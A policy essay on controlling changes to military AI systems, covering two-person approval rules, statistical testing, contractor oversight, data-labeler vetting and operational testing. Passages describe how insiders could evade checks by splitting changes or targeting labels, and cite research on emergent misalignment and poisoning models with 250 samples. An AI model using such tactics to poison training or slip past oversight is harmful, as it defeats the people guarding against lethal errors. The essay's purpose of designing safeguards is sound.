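The easiest rule to enforce automatically is one based on which component has changed. The scheduler already checks hashes, so it can require a second signature for any edit to the labeling guide, whatever reason the engineer gives. But it can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a new sentence about covered loads.

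A force could instead measure how much the model's behavior has changed, and require a second approval only when the change exceeds a set amount. This would catch some changes that sound harmless, but only after training, and only in the behaviors that the force tests. Domingues and colleagues show that a single score can miss substantial differences in behavior. On Betley's eight questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, even though they had become more discriminatory. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed substantially in at least one of eight specific behaviors, most often deception.

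The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it difficult to generalize from particular tests. It may eventually be possible to flag risky jobs before they run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

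Whether a change needs two approvals can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Courtney (2026) proposes three tiers of certification for military AI. Office chatbots and similar tools would go through an automated check within 72 hours. Intelligence analysis aids and other support tools would get a 15-day review, in which one service builds on another's certification. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need a full assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular use.

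Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, worries that the board running this scheme could become a bottleneck. He therefore proposes that the board approve the lowest tier automatically, and that its powers return to the services if it misses its deadlines in the first 18 months.

These tiers sort models by their use. The drone force's detector is an analysis aid while an analyst looks at the boxes it draws, but it becomes part of a targeting system once the language model turns those boxes into recommendations to engage. The detector moves up a tier even though nobody has changed its weights, so the force has to treat a new use as a change too.

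The need for a second approver also depends on whether the force can reverse a change's effects. An engineer who lowers a threshold can restore it in minutes, but nobody can undo a strike that the lower threshold led to. Changes to a threshold that affects strikes should therefore need two approvals, however easy the threshold is to reset.

### The Pentagon's rule for modified autonomous weapons

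The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original weapon's, enough that the earlier approvals no longer cover it.

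The directive can require a new review even when nobody has changed the model, unlike a rule based only on components. For example, moving an autonomous weapon from open desert to a crowded town could require one.

The directive does not define "substantially differ," though, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets. The exemption includes systems that suggest targets to the operator, so the drone force's recommendations would not need senior review. The directive still requires appropriate testing of any change made to semi-autonomous weapons after the initial operational tests, to check that critical safety features have not got worse. It does not cover unarmed drones.

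The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It is also unclear how often the review has been used. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The directive was still in force in mid-2026, when a Senate committee approved a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A vote to open debate on the bill failed on July 14 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

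A weapon needs no new review when an earlier approval already covers it. The drone force could approve routine changes in advance on the same principle. Two approvers might sign a plan that allows up to 5,000 new images a month from three named regions, with the same labeling guide, filters and settings, as long as the model's test results stay within fixed limits. One engineer could then retrain the model under the plan without a second approver for each job. The scheduler could check the number of images and the settings, but it could not detect whether the engineer had chosen a slanted set of images.

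### Testing for a doubled error rate

The limits on test results need a number. Suppose the current system wrongly recommends engaging in 1 percent of test scenarios, and the force wants to detect a rise to 2 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good (5 percent significance), and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real doubling (80 percent power). The standard formula turns those two choices into the figures 1.96 and 0.84, and gives the number of scenarios for each version:

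(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

In a typical test, the old version would make about 23 wrong recommendations and the new one about 46. The force can save effort by running both versions on the same scenarios. If the new version repeated all the old version's mistakes and made an equal number of new ones, about 800 scenarios would be enough.

Even with 2,300 scenarios per version, the test would miss one in five real doublings of the error rate. An average also hides errors concentrated in one type of scenario. Suppose white pickups near market towns make up 2 percent of the scenarios, and the system's error rate for them jumps from 1 percent to 30 percent. The overall rate would rise only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and the test would miss that more than half the time. The force would need a separate test, with its own scenarios and limit,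 for each group it cares about.

Errors can also cancel out. If a new version wrongly recommends engaging civilian pickups more often but civilian flatbeds less often, the total number of wrong recommendations may stay the same.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

An engineer who wanted to avoid a second approval could spread one large change over many small updates. Suppose ten updates take the rate of wrong recommendations from 1 percent to 2 percent, each adding a tenth of a percentage point. If the force compares each version only with the one before, a test with 2,300 scenarios would flag any single step about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than it would flag an unchanged model. Detecting a step that small reliably would take about 160,000 scenarios per version.

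Ten well-meaning engineers could cause the same rise with one reasonable change each.

The remedy is a cumulative-change rule, which compares every new version with the last one that two people fully reviewed. The tenth update would then count as a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the test would have its full 80 percent chance of catching it. The Pentagon's directive likewise compares a modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not with the latest update. The Air Force's nuclear software rules also count small changes together.

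Whoever chooses the version used for comparison could defeat this rule by switching to a newer version after each update, so that switch should also need two approvals. Repeated testing also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which could reach 40 percent over ten harmless updates unless the force demands stronger evidence from each test and runs more scenarios.

Because tests miss some changes, the force should also count edits. It could require a full review after every ten updates, or once a tenth of the training images have changed, even if the test scores look normal. The count should combine edits to both models. Otherwise, one engineer could lower the detector's threshold while another instructed the language model to favor engaging in uncertain cases, and each change would look minor by itself.

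The drone force would probably be safest requiring two approvals for all nine kinds of edit and for any new use, and exempting only retraining that stays within a signed plan. A bad test result would cancel the exemption. Edits outside the plan would need two approvals even if the model tested well, because the tests miss too much. The exemption would save reviewers a lot of time if most changes were routine additions of images, but most changes would still need a second approver if engineers often had to rewrite the labeling guide or adjust the settings.

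## Dividing the work between contractors and government

The drone force can require two signatures for an edit to its labeling guide because it stores the guide on its own computers, but it has no such control over the company that trained its language model. That company's engineers chose the data, the reward and the filters, and the force received the finished product. A joint-approval rule that applies only to officers and officials would therefore not cover most of the decisions that shaped the model.

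### Who does what with commercial models

The most detailed public account concerns Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. The account emerged from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on a declaration by the company's head of public sector work that the government did not rebut.

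Anthropic trains and tunes the model, then delivers it to the Department of War or to a prime contractor, which holds the main contract. The Department and its cloud providers test the model on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with human ones. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Claude Gov also has a program that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

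Amazon's cloud has been an important host. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that Claude was then the only leading model on classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to deploy there. It is less clear who can open the weights file, because an agency can run a model without being able to copy or alter it.

OpenAI keeps more control over its classified service. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software around the model that enforces limits. This includes classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden uses, which OpenAI runs and updates. Its security-cleared engineers also help the government use the system. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field.

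An OpenAI employee could change which military requests get answered by tightening a classifier, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI mentions no requirement that the Department approve such an update. The Department thus let OpenAI have more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, although OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes."

ChatGPT runs in an authorized government cloud on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company does not use data from the platform to train its "public or commercial models." That wording does not rule out using the data to train a model for government use only. The Department of War said at the platform's launch that Google's Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, so an answer can change because the search results changed.

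New versions arrive quickly. When ChatGPT joined the platform in August, staff were using GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. It is unclear from the public accounts who approves such a switch. The Department's approval of these services for sensitive data concerns the security of the hosting, but a model on a secure computer can still be badly slanted. When the Department of War announced Grok for Government, it named the two offices expanding the use of AI but did not say who tunes Grok, holds its weights or installs updates.

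The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System and connects models to its display. A change in what an officer sees could therefore come from Palantir or from the maker of a model. There appears to be no full public account of who must approve either kind of change.

In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ordered the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But before delivery, the company makes nearly all the decisions about training.

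### Four ways to divide the work

If a company trains the model and the government releases it, as with Claude Gov, the company collects the data, trains and tunes the model, and delivers the weights with their hash. The force tests the model, two officials sign the release, and a deployer installs the file that matches the hash. The company can complete every step that sets the weights without the force, and the force can write the standing instructions, set the thresholds and choose the reference documents without the company.

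The two officials approve a file that neither saw being made, so they depend on tests, which are poor at finding deliberately hidden faults. The force could write stronger terms into the contract, such as two company approvers for every training job and a signed manifest with every delivery. Those terms would help against one rogue engineer, but not if the company's managers wanted the model altered.

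A force that fine-tunes a supplier's base model controls the last stage of training. Its staff prepare the images and labels, an engineer runs the fine-tuning, and testers and officials decide on release. The supplier alone can still plant or overlook a fault in the base model, and the fault may survive fine-tuning. The force can complete every later step on its own, including training that weakens the supplier's safety measures without the supplier's knowledge.

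Whether the force can check a fine-tuning run depends on where the weights are held. If the force holds them, it can repeat the run and compare hashes. Some suppliers instead keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service, training the model on their own computers with examples the customer uploads. The force then cannot confirm that the supplier used only those examples, and one person at the supplier could alter the job alone.

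The US government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and contractors run them. A drone force could also divide its work this way. It would own the computers, images and model weights, while a contractor's staff did the labeling, training and testing. A government official would still decide whether to release the model. But the contractor could complete every technical step without government staff, and two approvers who both worked for the contractor would answer to the same management.

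If the government owned the machines, it could program the scheduler to reject any job without a government employee's signature. This check would work only if government employees also administered the scheduler, since a contractor's administrator could switch it off. A facility run this way could easily fine-tune a vehicle detector, but it would probably have to buy its large language models from a company, and those models would include any faults from the company's training.

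The force could also hire a second contractor to check the first, as the Air Force does for nuclear weapon software. The first contractor trains the model and hands over the data, code and weights. The second repeats the training run, tests the result on its own footage and reports directly to the force, which decides whether to release the model.

The first contractor still chooses the images and settings alone, although it knows someone will review them. A careless checker can pass a bad model on its own, but it cannot release one. The office that wants the model could on its own pick a lenient checker, unless a separate authority must approve the choice, as with nuclear software. If the first contractor will not hand over its data and code, the checker can do little more than test the finished model.

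### What a contractor may decide

US law reserves some work for government employees. A 1998 statute calls a function inherently governmental if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Commanding troops and committing the government to a policy are clear cases. Gathering information and giving advice usually don't count. A contractor may therefore test the drone model and recommend its release, but an official should decide whether to release it.

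This rule is hard to apply to training because a technical setting can contain a policy decision. When a contractor's engineer sets the penalty for a missed military truck at 4, the engineer also decides how many civilian trucks the force will accept mislabeling as military, even though the choice is formally only an entry in a settings file.

White House guidance on contracting warned in 2011 that a contractor's work can be so close to the final product that it takes the decision away from the official. A release official who receives one finished model, one test summary and a deadline is in a similar position. A written order that fixes the penalty before training would keep the decision with an official.

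Separate rules on organizational conflicts of interest are meant to stop a company from writing requirements that favor its own product, gaining an unfair advantage from inside information, or judging work in which it has a stake. All three problems could arise if one AI company checked another. The checker would see a competitor's training data and might win business by failing the competitor's model. If the checker also supplied models to the military, it would have a reason to design tests that favored its own models.

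An agency can accept safeguards, such as keeping the checking staff apart from the sales staff, or it can waive the rule. It may be tempted to waive the rule because few companies can inspect a large model. The rules apply at the company level, so they do not stop two engineers at one company from approving each other's jobs.

The government can also fail to separate duties. The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment of a suspect supplier to the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case, Emil Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating the company's contract, and the district court found that this broke the regulations.

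### Rights to inspect and retrain

A military force can inspect a model only if its contract gives it the right and the means to do so. Under the Pentagon's usual rules for custom software, that right depends largely on who paid for development.

| Who paid for development | What the government can usually do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use, change and share the software freely |
| The government and the company | Use and share it for government purposes, normally for five years, then freely |
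| The company alone | Use it within much narrower limits |
| The company, for a commercial product | Whatever the company's standard license allows, unless the two sides negotiate other terms |

A force that paid for its vehicle detector could therefore hand it to another contractor for checking, but it might have no right to see how the commercial language model used alongside it was made. The rules are also written mainly for programs, documents and technical data, and model weights do not fit neatly into any of these categories.

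The Department has known for some time that buyers need to settle this early. Its responsible-AI checklist, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, asks whether the requirements cover usage rights, access to data pipelines and "access for model auditing." It also asks whether the buyer and supplier have budgeted for audits and retraining, and who is accountable if a purchased system goes wrong.

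The checklist predates the January 2026 strategy, which made "any lawful use" a standard contract term. That term determines what the military may do with a model, but it does not obviously entitle anyone to inspect the weights or training data, or to show them to an outside checker. A force would need to request each of these rights explicitly, preferably while suppliers are still competing for the contract. Once its units depend on one model, the supplier can charge much more for access or refuse it.

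Even full rights may be of little practical use without the original records. A force that owns the weights but never received the list of training images cannot repeat the training run. It can fine-tune the model further, but without having checked the original training.

### A review body inside the company

If outsiders cannot see the training, a supplier's own staff might provide some check. A former Google DeepMind employee has drafted a framework for a seven-member body that would review an AI company's government contracts. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that serve government customers. The seventh would be someone from outside AI research, such as a lawyer who specializes in armed conflict. Two or three members would hold top secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries.

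The body would apply two standards. A person must exercise real control over each use of force, and the company's AI must not use bulk data to profile anyone who is not already a specific subject of investigation. Before the signing of any contract that might breach either standard, the body would have ten business days to review it, and could extend the review by ten more.

The body's findings would be advisory. The chief scientist or chief executive could override them but would have to give the body a written explanation within 30 days, and an annual report to the company's AI staff would give the number of overrides. Six of the seven members could send a disputed finding to the board, or five if it concerned the use of force. The body could veto only the removal or weakening of the company's tools for monitoring customers and suspending their service.

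That veto would probably be the hardest part for the Pentagon to accept. For targeting work, the framework would require a connection that lets the company cut off service within 72 hours, and it would keep models off isolated networks, where the company could not monitor them. The Pentagon has already fallen out with Anthropic over limits that existed only in a contract.

A company body is not a public check, however carefully its designer protects it. The chief scientist appoints the members and can remove them with a written explanation. The annual report goes to employees, not to voters or Congress, and attorney-client privilege keeps the findings confidential. Company leaders who wanted a contract badly enough could override every finding and lawfully keep their reasons secret. The framework allows the company to retire the standards if Congress passes laws at least as strong, which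 is a partial admission of this limit.

The body would also review contracts, not training jobs, so it would never review the work of an engineer who slanted the reward while training a model for an approved customer. To catch that, the company would need to require joint approval in its own training pipeline, and the contract would have to let government inspectors confirm that it did.

### Can officials judge what they approve?

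A government signature adds little if the person signing cannot follow the work, and the nuclear two-person rule would exclude such a person. An official who has never trained a model could confirm that two hashes match but might not notice that the test images came from the training set.

The force needs five experts, rather than hundreds, for a quorum of three out of five. However, they would have to be people whom AI companies also want to hire, usually for much more money.

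Federally funded research and development centers could supply some of them. These are independent organizations, often run by nonprofits or universities, that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. RAND and MITRE each run several. The centers generally may not compete with companies for ordinary government work, so a supplier has less reason to worry about showing them its weights. But their staff are still contractors, so they can advise on a release but not decide it. The centers also depend on their sponsors for money, and a sponsor may want the model in service.

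The national laboratories have large computers and long experience with secret work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has already deployed models there. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's work on warheads, a useful precedent for two expert groups checking each other. Because the laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, their reviewers would not answer to the commander who wants the model. The laboratories would still need people who understand drone video, which is a different skill from designing warheads.

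Embedding engineers would work faster, but their employer matters. OpenAI's engineers inside the Department can explain the company's models to officials better than almost anyone. But they should not count toward a government quorum, because they would be approving their employer's work. A government engineer stationed at the supplier could examine data and settings before a training job ran, much as Pentagon inspectors already work inside arms factories. After a few years there, the engineer might start to see problems as the company does, so the force would need to rotate engineers through the post.

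For its vehicle detector, the drone force could own the computers and the weights, let a contractor do the training, and require a government signature on every training job. An outside laboratory could then repeat the runs. These arrangements already exist elsewhere in government. For the language model, officials can control the release, the instructions and the reference documents, but none of the public accounts from 2026 describes a government official approving a supplier's training run.

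## Data labelers whose work shapes the model

The people who label a military model's training data also tend to work for contractors. For the drone force's detector, labelers draw boxes around vehicles. On some projects, they also mark the object each pixel belongs to, which is called semantic segmentation. For the language model that recommends whether to engage, labelers write sample questions and answers, or pick the better of two answers. Training then pushes the model toward the labels and answers they chose.

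The detector learns what a military truck is only from the labels. If labelers mark every pickup with a gun rack as military, the detector will too. People are harder to classify than trucks. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that a system trained to treat groups of armed men as targets could mistakenly target hunters, or guests at a festival where people customarily carry rifles. They call for more diversity among the people who collect and label the data.

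The definition of a Hamas operative reportedly had a large effect on how many people Lavender, an Israeli military system, identified. In the Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), intelligence officers said that Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said the number kept changing with the definition, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defense workers. The unit that built Lavender checked a random sample and found it 90 percent accurate, but the result of such a check also depends on the definition. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists and calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. It is unclear how much the training labels contributed. Fortune (2024), summarizing the original investigation, reports that the training data included some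 civil defense workers, while the Guardian found no details of the training data in the same accounts.

### Who labels data for the Pentagon

Project Maven used anonymous gig workers in its early days. According to The Intercept (2019), Google sent satellite images and labeling instructions in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a company that gave small online tasks to gig workers. The workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Many of CrowdFlower's workers were in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and sites like it paid as little as $1 an hour. A worker who doesn't know what the images are for has little reason to sabotage the labels, but also can't warn anyone that an instruction makes no military sense.

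The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) found that the Australian company Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, some for Somali speech data. One man who had fled Somalia transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya and never learned who the client was. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks belonged to a military contract. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025) describes a Syrian asylum seeker in Bulgaria who labeled satellite images for a company that had recruited her in a refugee camp.

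The largest labeling contract now belongs to Enabled Intelligence, a startup in Falls Church, Virginia, that labels classified data in its own offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven in 2022, invited bids for the contract, called Sequoia, in 2024. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labeling effort to date and posted the full requirements on a classified website. Enabled Intelligence won the contract in September 2025. The agency can place orders for up to seven years. NGA's *Contract Announcements* gives a ceiling of $708.3 million, but the agency may spend much less.

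Enabled Intelligence doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. It then had more than 130 employees, so roughly three in four had just started. By October 2026 it had 150 employees in Virginia and had added secure facilities, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). Wyman's *AI startup seeks neurodiverse workforce in downtown St. Louis* reports that the company opened an office in St. Louis because NGA's campus there was growing.

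Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among Enabled Intelligence's partners. In August 2026 the company added Seekr as a subcontractor, which will build AI agents to speed up labeling and quality checks (Edwards, 2026, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*). At least five companies therefore have a part in the work, and it is unclear which of them label images.

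Scale AI, a larger company that Meta has backed, worked on Maven for four years but lost the Sequoia competition. That same month it won a different Pentagon deal capped at $100 million, with a first data-preparation project worth $40.7 million (Axios, *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*, 2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the cap to $500 million. The deal covers software as well as labeling, and any part of the Department can order work without a new competition (Harris, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, 2026). The company's labelers in St. Louis mark up infrared and radar images for target recognition, among other tasks.

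Scale AI provides both labeling and "testing and evaluation" under an Army contract. If a military force bought both services for the same model, the company would be testing a model trained on its own labels, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

### Vetting a labeler

Enabled Intelligence's job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* requires a US citizen who can work on site and is eligible for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The pay is $20 to $24, presumably an hour, and a high school diploma is optional. The vetting is far stricter than anything CrowdFlower's workers went through. But a clearance mainly shows whether someone can be trusted with secrets, while a member of a nuclear two-person team must also hold a reliability certificate, be assigned to the particular task and be able to notice when a partner does something wrong.

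The job advertisement asks for labelers who can work independently. A labeler who marks a civilian truck as military does so alone, and perhaps nobody else will look at that image. Having two people work together on every image would be very expensive, so a force has to get a second opinion in other ways. The right way depends on which risks it wants to guard against.

### Careless errors, biased instructions and sabotage

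Careless errors are by far the most common problem. Enabled Intelligence puts its accuracy at about 95 percent, which would leave 50,000 wrong labels in a million. Some differences between labelers have other causes. *Who and What?* (2026) found that people working from the same guidelines still labeled some items differently, largely for individual reasons. If the wrong labels are scattered, the many correct ones tend to outweigh them in training.

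An error in the instruction sheet affects all the labelers' work in the same way. A sheet usually combines written rules with example images and is seldom published, as *Thinking Like an Annotator* (2023) points out. Suppose 3 percent of the million images show covered flatbeds and the sheet's author decides that these are military. Labelers working in good faith will then consistently mark 30,000 vehicles as military. If 100 people share the work equally, one labeler could change at most 10,000 labels, even by getting every one wrong.

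The best evidence on how instructions affect labelers' work comes from language data. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 sets of test questions that crowd workers had written after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73 percent of the examples in a set shared one simple word pattern, as did about 61 percent of the questions the workers wrote. For two of the sets, the researchers compared instructions with and without examples, and the pattern was much less common without them. Writing questions leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label for a truck in an image, so the effect on image labels may be smaller.

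The same patterns appeared in the questions set aside for testing, and models scored better on the questions that fitted them. A drone force could overestimate its detector in the same way. If the tester's labelers use the same instruction sheet as the training labelers, a detector that marks every covered flatbed as military will get full marks for doing so. An independent laboratory therefore needs its own instructions as well as its own labelers.

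Sabotage is the rarest of the three risks and the hardest to find, because a saboteur can choose which few labels to change.

### Voting and agreement

The simplest check is to give each image to three labelers and take the majority. If each is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, and there are only two classes, the majority is wrong

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725 of the time.

Having three people label each vehicle independently and keeping the majority label would cut errors in a million labels from 50,000 to about 7,250, at three times the cost. The real improvement would be smaller, because some vehicles are hard for every labeler to identify.

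Voting also restrains a saboteur, who can change a label only when at least one of the other two labelers makes a mistake, which happens about 10 percent of the time. Changing 250 labels would take more than 2,500 attempts, and in about 2,300 of them the saboteur would be on record disagreeing with both colleagues.

To measure how well labelers agree, a force has to allow for chance. Suppose two people label the same 100 vehicles.

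| | Second labeler: military | Second labeler: civilian |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: military | 5 | 5 |
| First labeler: civilian | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But each marked 10 percent of the vehicles as military, and two people who did that at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

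(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score is modest because the two labelers agreed on only five of the 15 vehicles that either of them called military. For this kind of reason, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) recommends a measure suited to the task over a single percentage. A claim of 95 percent accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how common each class was.

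Agreement says nothing about the instructions, however. Two labelers who faithfully follow a bad sheet can have a kappa of 1.

### Planted items, random assignment and signatures

A supervisor can also mix in images whose correct labels are known. This quickly exposes a careless labeler, but a saboteur can hide among ordinary mistakes. Suppose each labeler handles 10,000 images, including 200 planted ones. An honest labeler with a 5 percent error rate gets about ten planted images wrong. A saboteur with the same error rate who also changes 250 labels at random gets about 15 wrong, but around 8 percent of honest labelers would do at least that badly by chance. A saboteur who changes the labels of only one type of vehicle might not be given any planted images of that type.

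Random assignment makes targeted sabotage much harder. Suppose the million images include 2,000 of white pickups near market towns, and software assigns the images at random to 100 labelers. Each person sees about 20 of the pickups, so mislabeling 250 of them would take at least 13 people working together. On a classified project with only ten cleared labelers, each would see about 200, and two people would be enough.

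Labelers can sign each finished batch, just as approvers sign a training manifest. A signature doesn't prevent a bad label, but if the force later catches a saboteur, it can remove everything that person signed and retrain the model. Seekr and Enabled Intelligence plan a similar chain of custody that links labels to identified workers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny*).

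None of these measures checks the author of the instruction sheet, so two people should approve it. This is one of the easiest places to add a second approver, because the sheet may be only a few pages long and one person can read all of it. One approver should understand the labeling, and the other should know the region and the rules on targeting. They should also approve the example images, because examples strongly influenced the crowd workers in Parmar's study. Before signing, they could have two groups label the same 500 images, one using the old sheet and one using the new, and look at the vehicles the groups labeled differently.

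Supervisors also give instructions that are never added to the sheet, such as a quick answer to a new labeler's question about covered loads. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the need to train new labelers is a sign of gaps in the written guidelines, and that project leaders should add the missing knowledge to them. The approvers would then see it. Frequent revisions would make joint approval more burdensome, though. On Maven, engineers improved the guidelines over the first month of labeling, and each improvement would have needed two signatures.

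### Finding 250 altered labels in a million

Someone could also check the finished labels by reading a random sample. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents can compromise a language model, even though the largest models tested trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The number may be different for truck labels, but the finding illustrates how few bad examples a random sample might need to catch.

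If 250 labels in a million have been altered, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 planted labels among one million, a reviewer would have to read about 12,000 chosen at random. At ten seconds each, that takes 33 hours, which is reasonable for an important model. If the same 250 were hidden among ten million labels, the reviewer would have to read about 120,000.

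A reviewer can see an altered label without recognizing it as sabotage. A sample of 12,000 labels would contain three altered ones on average, along with about 600 honest mistakes if the labelers were 95 percent accurate. A reviewer who spotted every error would still not know which three were deliberate. If the saboteur had chosen doubtful cases, such as flatbeds with covered loads, the reviewer might accept the altered labels as reasonable. A reviewer who recognizes only one altered label in ten would need to check 120,000 labels for a 95 percent chance of recognizing at least one.

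The reviewer is much more likely to find altered labels by sampling from the group that contains them. If all 250 altered labels are among the 2,000 white pickups near market towns, a random sample of just 23 of those pickups has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of a few hundred would show an error rate well above the usual 5 percent, which carelessness would not easily explain. As with test scenarios, it makes sense to sample separately from every group where a mistake could get civilians killed.

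*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that even when data is labeled correctly, other information attached to it can lead a language model to choose wrong answers.

### When a model does the labeling

AI agents like those Seekr is building for Enabled Intelligence could make labeling much faster and would remove some opportunities for human sabotage. A force can also rerun a labeling model, much as it can repeat a training run, to confirm that nobody changed its output, which it cannot do with a human labeler.

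But the model's errors will be more systematic than those of 100 people. If it mistakes covered flatbeds for military trucks, it will probably do so throughout the million images. Voting and kappa lose most of their value because three copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly, even on their mistakes. The same problem arises if one model labels the images and a closely related model checks the labels.

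These models also work from written guidelines, so instructions still matter. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that revising the guidelines produced small but consistent improvements in accuracy. An insider could affect every label in a dataset by changing the labeling model or its instructions, without recruiting labelers or altering labels one by one. Changes to either should therefore need two approvals, like any other edit that can change the detector's disposition.

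People will probably still check some of the machine's labels. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* says that they must be able to reject a model's suggestions and that someone should check the final test data independently. A drone force could go further by having people label part of the test set without seeing any suggestions. The classified requirements for Sequoia, the Pentagon's largest labeling contract, may already include such checks, but the public record on it contains little beyond the company's own accuracy figure.

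## Operational testers as a required second approver

A detector trained on carefully checked labels can still fail when the video is blurred and a tired analyst has seconds to decide. Operational testers look for these failures by having people like those who will use the system in combat try it in realistic conditions, and judging whether it helps them do the job. Developmental testers start earlier and check whether the system meets its technical specifications.

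For the drone force, an operational test would have ordinary analysts review the detector's boxes during live flights. It would show how often they accept a wrong box, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational testing across the Pentagon. A letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026) traces the office to scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office already has the legal independence that a colleague of the training engineer lacks, so one option is to require its approval before a model is released.

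### What the law lets testers do

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to appoint a civilian as Director, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The president can remove the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director and staff are independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons. They can report their views directly to the secretary, send observers to any operational test and see any Department record they consider necessary. Their access to records may not cover a supplier's training data if the supplier never gave it to the Department.

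A second statute, the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, bars employees of a major weapon's contractor from taking part in the required operational test, unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate or support the system in combat too. OpenAI's engineers, who help the government use the company's models, might qualify for that exception. The statute also bars a company that helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for judging it.

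An operational test of a major program cannot start until the Director approves the plan. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot move past low-rate initial production, the small first batches of a weapon, until the congressional defense committees have that report.

However, the report does not have to be favorable. The secretary could order full production the day after the Director reported to Congress that the weapon was ineffective. The Pentagon can also put a weapon into use before the report exists, in which case the Director must send one as soon as practicable.

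These rules fit software poorly because a force can copy a model from one drone to a thousand overnight, so there is no small first batch to hold back. Congress has also loosened the rules for software. A law of December 18, 2025, reproduced in the notes to the same statute, set up a separate testing pathway for new software programs and any others the secretary designates. Programs on this pathway are exempt from initial operational testing, and the Director may not require advance approval of their tests. But the Director gets unrestricted access to their raw test data and evaluates them throughout their life cycles. War on the Rocks interprets the law as giving some programs access to this pathway without guaranteeing it.

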